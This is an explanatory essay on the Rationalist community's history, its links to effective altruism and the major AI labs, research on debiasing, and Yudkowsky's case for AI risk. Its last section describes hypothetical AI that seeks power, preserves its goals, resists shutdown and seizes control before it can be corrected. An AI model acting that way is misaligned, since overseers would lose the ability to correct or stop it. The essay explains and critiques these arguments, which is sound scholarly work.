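# How the Rationalist community shaped the founding and leadership of the leading AI labs

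## Who are the Rationalists, and which groups grew out of them?

The Rationalist community is a loose movement that formed in the 2000s around a few blogs, mainly Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members try to find and correct systematic errors in their own thinking, using psychology and probability theory. By "rationality" they mean both believing what is true and acting in ways that achieve one's goals. The capital R distinguishes them from the unrelated philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Most of the movement's institutions are in Berkeley, California, and many members live in shared houses around San Francisco Bay.

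Rationalists were also among the first people to organise around the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Some of them, and some of their donors, had dealings with the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. People disagree about how much those dealings mattered. In *Rationalists*, a hostile primer on the movement, Kleske (2026) writes that all three companies "trace their intellectual DNA" to it. The claim is too broad to test, because it could mean that the founders belonged to the movement, read its blogs, took its supporters' money, or met its members at a conference.

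### From a mailing list to a movement

The Rationalists' history starts with a 1990s email list. The Extropians, a group of mostly libertarian technology enthusiasts who took their principles from the philosopher Max More, used it to discuss life extension, nanotechnology and other ways of escaping human biological limits, a programme known as transhumanism. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post introducing two essays on the group, lists among its prominent members the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong. The post reports that a surprising amount of today's argument about AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) was already in the list's archive in 1996.

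In April 1999, Yudkowsky, self-taught and then nineteen years old, started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to drive technological change. He described it as an offshoot of the Extropian list, with the goal of reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST*). He would admit people who could offer "time, brains, influence, or money", and he expected to require less dedication from interested millionaires because brains were plentiful and money was short. He also reserved a subject tag for objections to errors of reasoning in other people's posts. So Yudkowsky was already focused on AI, encouraging people to challenge each other's reasoning and seeking rich patrons ten years before LessWrong opened.

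Another of Yudkowsky's lists, SL4, followed ten months later. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of his scale for how startling a future technology is to the person hearing about it. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. (LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list to around 2001, which is too late.) The list is slightly older than the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky founded with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins and which came into legal existence that July. The break with the Extropians was friendly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky invited them to an online discussion and thanked their organisation, the Extropy Institute, for the use of its chat server.

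The Singularity Institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky came to think that such AI would be dangerous, and the institute turned to studying the danger. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, and in 2006 it held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 it sold its name and the conference, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

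An AI institute gave rise to a movement about reasoning because, according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky wanted more people who could help make AI safe. He had grown exasperated with people on SL4 who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational, and had tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. He then worked on AI safety himself, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to train others to reason well enough to help. *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant's memoir, supports this account, relating that its writer was so bad at one piece of basic Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky ended up writing a whole guide to the theorem. Many people who came later wanted the lessons in reasoning for their own sake and met the argument about AI afterwards.

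The lessons appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Hanson started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky as the other main author. Rice reproduces an early snapshot of the site that lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Hal Finney, who was another Extropian, and academics outside that scene, such as the economist Justin Wolfers. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the several hundred essays that readers call the Sequences, the movement's founding texts. In February 2009 he used them to seed his own site, LessWrong, where any registered user could post and readers voted on what they read. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

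Fiction attracted people whom essays on probability might not have reached. From February 2010 to March 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel in which Harry studies magic as an experimental scientist would. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through the novel. The novel also led some donors to MIRI. Rice records that the institute asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and four named the book.

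Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI to teach the movement's techniques in workshops. In February 2013 the psychiatrist Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander and was by then one of LessWrong's most popular writers, started the blog Slate Star Codex. He took it down in 2020 in a dispute with *The New York Times* over the use of his full name, and since January 2021 he has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten. The blog covers medicine, politics and science as well as AI, and it reached many people in the technology industry who had never read the Sequences.

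By then LessWrong was losing its writers. LessWrong's history dates the departures to around 2013 and attributes them to the movement's success: members had moved to the Bay Area and could talk in person, CFAR and MIRI took up their time, and the best-known authors wanted blogs where nobody would ask whether a post was on topic. Activity was lowest in 2016 and 2017. A full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017, and in 2021, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit with wider aims. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The dispersal matters for any later claim of influence because it spread the movement over dozens of blogs, houses and employers, so the Rationalists could no longer be identified as the users of one website.

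### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA), the movement most often confused with the Rationalists, began separately among people asking how to give money away. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The movement took its name from the two projects' parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was named that year. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is the largest funder in effective altruism.

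Rationalists want to learn how to think more accurately and reach their goals more reliably, whatever those goals are. Effective altruists want to learn how to do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally, and may conclude that the answer is malaria nets or better conditions for farmed hens. Someone can be either without being the other. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, about 22%, called themselves effective altruists.

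The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that ran from 2005 to 2024, connected the Rationalists and effective altruists. Bostrom, the former Extropian, directed it, Ord was on its staff, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong also brought people into effective altruism. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% of respondents had first heard of the movement there, but by 2020 the figure was 8.2%. A person who joined in 2020 was much less likely to have come through the Rationalists than one who joined in 2012, so an effective altruist's job at an AI company is weaker evidence of Rationalist influence if that person joined the movement later.

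Concern about AI drew Rationalists and effective altruists together. Many effective altruists came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, since most of the people who will ever live may live then. On that view, preventing extinction is a very high priority. A Rationalist who expects dangerous AI within a few decades has a personal reason to care, even without longtermism, but both lines of thought support the same research and organisations. *My recollection of how this all got started* describes at first finding effective altruism appealing but not personally relevant, then thinking "yeah sure, I'm an EA I guess" once the movement took up AI safety.

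In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI and $1,035,000 to CFAR, plus $304,000 for a CFAR summer programme. It made the MIRI grant despite "strong reservations" about the institute's technical research, a phrase Rice quotes from the funder's explanation. It later gave MIRI larger grants, including one in 2020 of $7.7 million over two years.

### Who counts as a Rationalist

The Rationalist movement has no formal membership or required creed, so people draw its boundaries differently. Many who have friends in the movement and use its vocabulary call themselves "rationalist-adjacent", while others who found the scene dogmatic or neglectful of feeling call themselves "post-rationalist". The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres place the Rationalists in a larger bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Writers who want to hold the movement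 responsible for the AI industry have reason to define it broadly, while members who would rather not answer for its scandals have reason to define it narrowly.

The 2023 LessWrong survey, which drew 558 responses, gives a rough idea of the core. Three-quarters of respondents were cisgender men and 10% were women. Most were between 25 and 35, almost half lived in the United States, and 79% were non-Hispanic white. Two-thirds called themselves atheists. They tended to work in computing, engineering or the sciences. Their politics were more mixed than the movement's libertarian reputation suggests, with 32% liberal, 25% libertarian and 22% social democratic. Because respondents chose to fill in a long questionnaire, the results describe keen users of one website and are a poor guide to the movement's size. The 2016 survey had more than five times as many respondents. The wider readership is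 larger still, and Astral Codex Ten's readers hold regular meetups in about 200 cities.

For a history of the AI companies, it is more useful to sort people by their degree of connection to the Rationalists, as members, readers, donors or acquaintances, than to divide them into insiders and outsiders. A member takes part in the community by posting on LessWrong over some years, working at MIRI or CFAR, living among other Rationalists, or accepting the name "Rationalist". If a member founds a company, it is reasonable to look for the movement's habits in how the company runs.

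Reading Rationalist writing is weaker evidence of a connection to the community, because a reader may reject many of its ideas. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has praised the blog Slate Star Codex, but that alone shows only that he has read it.

Donors sometimes back a project for reasons the recipients would not share, so a donation does not by itself show that the donor holds the recipients' beliefs. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded MIRI despite having reservations about it. Thiel helped fund the first Singularity Summit, and Vitalik Buterin gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of Ethereum, the cryptocurrency he co-founded, in 2021.

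Acquaintances are people who have only met, hosted or worked with members. Wolfers was listed as a contributor to Overcoming Bias, but few people would call him a Rationalist. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both spoke at an effective altruist conference in California in 2015, which shows that they knew the organisers and were interested in the subject.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, and a person's closeness to the movement is a poor measure of how much it influenced their work. An acquaintance may have been able to start a company only because someone in the movement introduced him to an investor, while a devoted reader of the blogs may run his business exactly as he would have without them.

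### The three companies

DeepMind began in London as an independent start-up, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with its other main AI research team, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had run it from the start, explained the merger to employees in *Google DeepMind*. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI started in San Francisco as a nonprofit research laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

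| Company | Founded | Founders | Leaders in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Koray Kavukcuoglu (senior vice president, runs operations); Demis Hassabis (chairman) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Wojciech Zaremba, John Schulman and others | Sam Altman (chief executive) |
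| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah | Dario Amodei (chief executive) |

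## How did they propose to correct errors in human reasoning, and does it work?

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began publishing experiments in which people misjudged probabilities in predictable ways. People often judge by heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort but can leave out relevant information. Psychologists call the resulting systematic errors cognitive biases, and attempts to reduce them debiasing. The Rationalists hoped that anyone who learned which way a bias skews their judgment could correct for it.

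In one of these experiments, subjects read a description of a dull, orderly man named Bill. Many rated "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more probable than "Bill plays jazz". This is an error, known as the conjunction fallacy, because the first statement can be true only if the second is too. Being an accountant fits the description of Bill, so adding it makes the statement sound more plausible even though it makes it less likely.

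Wording can mislead people too. "Ninety per cent of patients survive this operation" and "ten per cent of patients die" describe the same operation. Yet *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reviews research in which physicians, as much as untrained patients, changed their preferences between treatments when the description switched from survival to death. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

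### Beliefs as probabilities

Experimental psychologists judge beliefs by the standards of probability theory and choices by those of decision theory, and Yudkowsky adopted both standards in the Sequences. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), he calls the pursuit of true beliefs epistemic rationality and the pursuit of one's goals instrumental rationality. He compares having a false belief to having a map that shows a bookcase where there is none, and being disappointed on going to fetch a book. He sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", which can include winning on behalf of other people.

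A person can be good at judging what is true but bad at achieving their goals, or the reverse. An excellent forecaster may never finish a project, and an entrepreneur with poor judgment about most things may still build the company she wanted. Training might therefore improve one ability without changing the other.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can do the full calculations for most real problems. In his view, the rest is an art of learning one's own flaws, avoiding self-deception and getting into the right emotional state to face the truth. Hunches and feelings also carry information about the world, so he rejects the popular picture of the rational person as Mr Spock from *Star Trek*.

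In practice a Rationalist tries to hold beliefs by degrees, saying "about 70% likely" where others might say "I think so", and to move the number when evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the move. Its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, the odds one should hold after seeing the evidence.

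Suppose one patient in five at a clinic has a disease, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives a patient who tests positive posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick. Anyone who guessed 90% ignored how rare the disease was to begin with, an error known as base-rate neglect. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first, would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

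The same rule explains why Rationalists work so hard to find evidence against their own views. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that favours what one already thinks. If a person would have seen a piece of evidence whether or not her theory was true, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change her confidence in the theory. She learns more by asking what she would expect to see if she were wrong, and then looking for it.

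Probabilities also let a person check her judgment against events. She is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of poorly calibrated experts who say they are 99% confident but are right only about 70% of the time. Good calibration in one subject may not carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident in their answers to general knowledge questions.

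A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but of little use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, depends on both calibration and how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. Its original form adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it rains and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it stays dry. Always answering 50% scores 0.5.

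Betting gives people a reason to report their probabilities honestly, because a bad estimate costs them money. Yudkowsky also argued that people cannot avoid betting. If someone offers a wager, at a million dollars to one, that a passing stranger has string in his pocket, both accepting and declining reveal something about how likely a person thinks it is. One reader objected that nobody has a probability in mind for every conceivable claim, such as whether a particular stranger is carrying string. Another answered that leaving a question alone is itself a decision with consequences, though often a sensible one. The objection accurately describes how people think, but Yudkowsky's point still holds as advice for questions on which a person has to act.

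### What CFAR taught

The Center for Applied Rationality turned the programme into four-day workshops. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Dan Keys, a research associate there, describes some of the techniques. Participants who noticed an important problem were to spend five minutes, timed by a clock, trying to solve it. They practised implementation intentions, which are plans that tie an action to a cue, such as "when I sit down with my coffee, I will open the draft". They learned to imagine what might go wrong with a plan and prepare for it. Instructors treated emotions as a source of information and motivation, and taught participants ways to align their emotions with their goals. Most participants practised on problems from their own lives, often about getting work done.

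Most of these techniques serve instrumental rationality. Much of the four-day workshop dealt with habits and feelings rather than the probability exercises a reader of the Sequences might have expected. More broadly, CFAR hoped to create a community of competent, clear-thinking and altruistic people who would solve important problems for the world.

Keys surveyed people about a week before they attended a workshop and again about a year later to see whether it had changed them. Of the 196 participants in workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was 27. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared. A rise of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

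| Measure | Change after about a year |
|---|---|
| Uses effective approaches to projects | +0.45 |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | +0.36 |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | +0.34 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 |
| Happiness | +0.19 |
| Confidence in solving problems | +0.16 |
| Score on a logic puzzle | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
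| Income | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |

Participants said they were happier and more effective, but they were not earning more or working longer hours. Keys also found no change in cognitive biases, though his test for them was weak. To keep people from improving simply by seeing a question twice, he gave each bias question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half after it, which left small groups. On calibration, anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first number one hears) and framing, the participants as a whole showed no statistically significant bias, so the survey could hardly have detected a reduction.

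Many people did get the logic puzzle wrong. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though it is tempting to say that one cannot tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is unmarried, married Jack is looking at her. 34% got it right before the workshop and 43% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the psychologists' original study, 14% answered correctly, compared with 46% of LessWrong readers in a 2012 survey. The readers may have learned to reason better from the site, or the site may attract people who like puzzles.

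The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Keys explains that a proper one would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. He offers some indirect checks instead. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at that age, compared with the 0.24 he recorded. People who answered the second survey after six months had improved as much as those who answered after fifteen, whereas steady maturing would probably have produced larger gains in the later group. When he followed up with people from the last two workshops until 88% had replied, the average benefit stayed the same.

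Self-reporting is a harder problem to correct for. Keys thinks the workshop may have changed which answers participants considered desirable, especially about planning for obstacles and having helpful emotions, which contribute to the two largest gains in the table. CFAR had also run a randomised trial in 2012, which found increases in confidence and emotional stability, but Keys warns that its small sample and long list of outcomes make false positives more likely. Altogether, the results are decent evidence that participants felt more capable after the workshops, but almost no evidence that their beliefs became more accurate.

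CFAR then published *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR’s Impact on Existential Risk* in January 2017, about alumni whose work bore on existential risk, especially AI safety. In its impact report for that year, CFAR (2017) acknowledged that it was hard to guess what such people would have done without CFAR. Interviews with alumni chosen for their promising work could not settle that question. Anna Salamon, a CFAR co-founder, concluded in *Comment reply* (2022) that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards a real art of rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. Staff had kept or dropped lessons largely by how useful they personally found them, and too little by whether the lessons helped anyone make lasting progress on problems outside the workshop.

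### Do the psychologists' trials work any better?

The best support for the Rationalists' ideas about probability comes from academic psychologists. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a short training module or to no training. Each year the volunteers chose questions from a list of 100 to 150 and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

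The training took less than an hour. Volunteers learned to start from how often similar events had happened before, to revise their forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence, to average independent estimates and to watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Readers of the Sequences would have recognised most of it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years, with Brier scores 6 to 11% better. The first-year comparison covered 232 trained and 152 untrained forecasters. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used for each forecast, and those who started from comparable past events did better than those who cited none of the principles. The principles drawn from political science were not associated with any improvement.

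The gain is modest but impressive for an hour's teaching, and it shows up in forecasts of real events whose outcomes nobody could have looked up. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so part of the gap could arise if the training put off less committed volunteers. In the last two years, about 83% of the forecasters were men and two-thirds reported some graduate education, which makes them a poor guide to the general public but a fairly good one to LessWrong readers.

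Morewedge and colleagues tested whether one training session could reduce specific biases and whether the effect would last. They recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh for their first experiment and 269 for their second. Each participant either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. The game put players in situations that provoked a bias, such as searching for a missing neighbour on limited evidence, then gave them feedback on how biased their decisions had been and had them practise. The video explained the biases and suggested remedies. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others) and blaming people's character for what their circumstances made them do. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does.

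Immediately after playing, people's bias scores were 46% lower in the first experiment and 32% lower in the second. Two or three months later, they were still 35% and 24% lower. In the first experiment, people who watched the video improved less than the players, with scores 19% lower immediately and 20% lower at the later test. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, where viewers' scores were 26% and 19% lower. Players also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the game didn't cover.

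These are big changes, but Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group. They randomly assigned people to the game or the video, so their results are good evidence that the game worked better overall. The evidence for the size of either improvement is much weaker, because people may do better on a second set of similar questions without any teaching. Right after training, the people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising biases and telling them apart, yet the players committed fewer of them. Practice with feedback did more good than being able to name a bias, which is most of what a reader gets from an essay.

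Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested a training game on 290 graduate business students. Because of their timetable, some students happened to play it before working on a business case in one of their courses, and others played it afterwards. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the students did not know that it tested for bias. Those who had already trained were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. The students were not randomly assigned to train before or after the case, but they had no reason to perform for the researchers, so this is stronger evidence of improvement outside the laboratory than another questionnaire would be.

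A newer review found a smaller average effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. In the 41 trials whose results were pooled, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws in its design, and the reviewers could not establish whether the students made better decisions outside class.

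The review *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* began after Elon Musk tweeted that schools should teach 50 cognitive biases to everyone at a young age. It found that games worked better than lectures and that training with good feedback reduced overconfidence. Confirmation bias hardly changed. This is a problem for the Rationalists, because confirmation bias is the one they most need to overcome if they are to change their minds about things they care about. The two studies that used games suggest that training can reduce it, at least for a while, so classroom methods may be part of the reason for the poor results.

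### Can a skilled arguer correct herself?

People tend to rate themselves as less susceptible to common biases than others are, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Psychologists disagree about why it exists. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested several explanations in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. One is that the people who show it most strongly really are less biased. Another is that people judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal their biases, but judge others by their behavior.

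An experiment with government risk analysts counts against the first explanation. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 analysts and 118 master's students. The analysts were more than half of those working on one European country's national risk assessment. Both groups showed less confirmation bias after a 40-minute training session, though again there was no untrained group for comparison. The blind spot shrank a little but remained, and its size did not correlate with how much confirmation bias a person showed. A Rationalist's sincere belief that she has trained herself out of her biases is therefore poor evidence that she has.

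Skill in reasoning may even make matters worse, because someone who has already chosen a conclusion can use what she knows about bias to defend it. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, citing the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to judge arguments in a biased way, because they had more knowledge to use against facts they disliked. When Yudkowsky told his mother about overconfident experts, he quickly added that she should apply the lesson to herself too. She was delighted and said she would "use it all the time". He also told an acquaintance about clever people who argue themselves into error. The next time Yudkowsky made a point the man disliked, the man accused him of being a clever arguer without identifying a flaw in the argument.

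Yudkowsky replies that people should first learn to be equally sceptical of conclusions they like and those they dislike. He resolved never to mention overconfidence to an audience without first warning them about motivated scepticism, the habit of demanding more proof for unwelcome claims. This is sensible, but it asks people to notice their own partiality, which the blind spot makes difficult. None of the trials described here tested whether teaching in this order helps.

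Scored forecasts and bets are a better safeguard because they do not depend on introspection, and a forecaster cannot improve a bad Brier score by arguing well. But they can only be scored if someone can settle the question. The Good Judgment forecasters answered questions that events would decide within months, and they could see how they ranked against one another. Forecasts about whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity cannot be scored that way. Rationalists have therefore had to rely on argument for the subject that came to matter most to them, with little of the feedback that made training work elsewhere.

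## Why did a movement about reasoning come to fear AI?

The Rationalists got their fear of AI from Yudkowsky, who began as an enthusiast. In 1997, still a teenager, he thought he could prove that people ought to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. He reconstructs the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays about his own mistakes. He reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another. If it has one, people still disagree about what it is and need a smarter mind to find out.

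Let p be the probability that nothing matters, and U(a) the value of an action a if something does:

expected utility of a = p × 0 + (1 − p) × U(a)

The first term is zero for every action, so only U(a) can favour one action over another. That step is sound, but it doesn't show whether building a superintelligence would be good or bad. To settle that, Yudkowsky had assumed that any reasoning able to move a superintelligence to act would match what people mean by "right", so if it wiped out humanity, that must have been the right thing to do.

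He writes that he was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and would have found this flaw if he had treated his own arguments as harshly. He had not yet heard of Kahneman, and the urgency of the project seemed to excuse him from defining "intelligence" or "meaning".

Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates his change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003, so it began around the time he founded the Singularity Institute. He accepted that a superintelligence could have terrible goals and began designing what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. At first he still expected to build it without much delay. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realising that he had avoided updating his plans for six years and had to tell himself "I'm not ready". A reader's comment on the essay places this in late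 2002. Yudkowsky wrote these recollections to teach people about bias, so they may make the events seem neater than they were. But his 1999 call to reach the Singularity as fast as possible confirms his original position.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky spread his case over many essays. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed all of them and still had to construct the argument himself. Karnofsky also reconstructed the argument, in a critique of the institute that he posted on LessWrong in May 2012. As he understood it, somebody may build a superintelligence within 20 to 100 years. It will probably pursue some goal, and people will not be able to stop it. Unless its makers have taken great care to give it a goal that fits what humans want, it will in effect wipe humans out.

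Intelligence, meaning skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, can vary independently of the goal itself. A program that plans brilliantly to make as many paperclips as possible would plan just as well if one instruction were changed so that it tried to make as few as possible. Intelligence alone therefore gives no reason to expect kindness, a point Yudkowsky had missed in 1997. This argument shows only that a brilliant and hostile machine is possible, so a critic can accept it and still expect the usual ways of building AI to produce decent goals.

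Most goals give a machine reasons to seek power, because it is more likely to achieve almost anything if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. Supporters of the institute often referred Karnofsky to a 2008 paper on this point by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Karnofsky objected that Omohundro took it for granted that an AI would have goals and act on them. A machine seeking power could harm people without hating them. Yudkowsky still makes this point by saying that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants, a comparison Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*

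An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at the research, so progress could be fast. Suppose a system takes a year to double its ability, and that doubling its ability also doubles its speed of research. If every doubling is equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the later ones happen within two years of the start. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year. If each is four times as hard, the second takes two years and the third takes four. The pace therefore depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Rationalists call a very rapid rise a "hard takeoff", and they fear it because it would leave people no time to notice a mistake and correct it.

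Human values are hard to specify. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a machine that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the centre of it, and an explosion kills her and throws her body out. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, but however many conditions he added, he could not be sure he had listed them all. The user of an ordinary program can notice the omission and try again, but a superintelligence that had already gained control might not allow a second attempt.

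In 2004, Yudkowsky published his proposed answer, coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and then act where those wishes agree, rather than write down human values themselves. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* explained it as what people would "want to want" if they were well informed, had heard all the arguments and were free of weakness of will. Another asked whose wishes would count, since luddites and technophiles, or capitalists and communists, want different futures. The reply was that many such disagreements come from culture and circumstance and might disappear with better information, but nobody has shown that they would. The proposal also doesn't explain how to make an AI pursue this goal, and one commenter thought Yudkowsky should at least provide a formal definition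 of "Friendly".

### Why a lesson in bias came first

In June 2006 Yudkowsky sent an email titled *Two draft papers* to SL4, the Extropians and several other lists. In it he announced two chapters for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom was co-editing. One was about AI. The other, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, explains why people might fail to take such dangers seriously even when the evidence is good.

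Several of its examples concern how large and unfamiliar the threat is. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern barely grows with the number of victims, the death of everyone may feel little worse than a large disaster. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, and people may discount human extinction in the same way because no one has experienced it.

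Other people's calm can mislead too. In one experiment, smoke seeped into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, but only 10% did when two others in the room had secretly agreed to ignore it. Yudkowsky suggests that someone who asks why nobody else is worried about extinction may likewise be checking how others react before reacting themselves.

Reassuring stories can mislead because people overestimate the chance that many separate things will all go right. Seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about 48% of the time, so a plan that needs all seven to keep humanity safe is slightly more likely to fail than to work.

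Yudkowsky also uses himself as an example of how people misjudge risk. People who know little about a technology often judge it as good or bad overall, so if they expect large benefits, they see only small risks. He had expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After studying the problems in detail, he still expected the benefits but now thought the most powerful technologies also had the most difficult risks.

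He had learned about this research by accident, from an unreferenced online description of an experiment on overconfidence. He found the result so hard to believe that he wrote to ask whether it was real. He thought somebody should have warned him, and that there should be "a curriculum for people like ourselves". The Sequences largely provided one. The lessons also helped with recruiting. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute, the institute's activities included "evangelism", as groundwork for a future team that would build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky later gave a broader reason. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he described CFAR as a way to spread the skills that had led people to see the AI problem, so that somebody would have them when the next "weird emergency" came.

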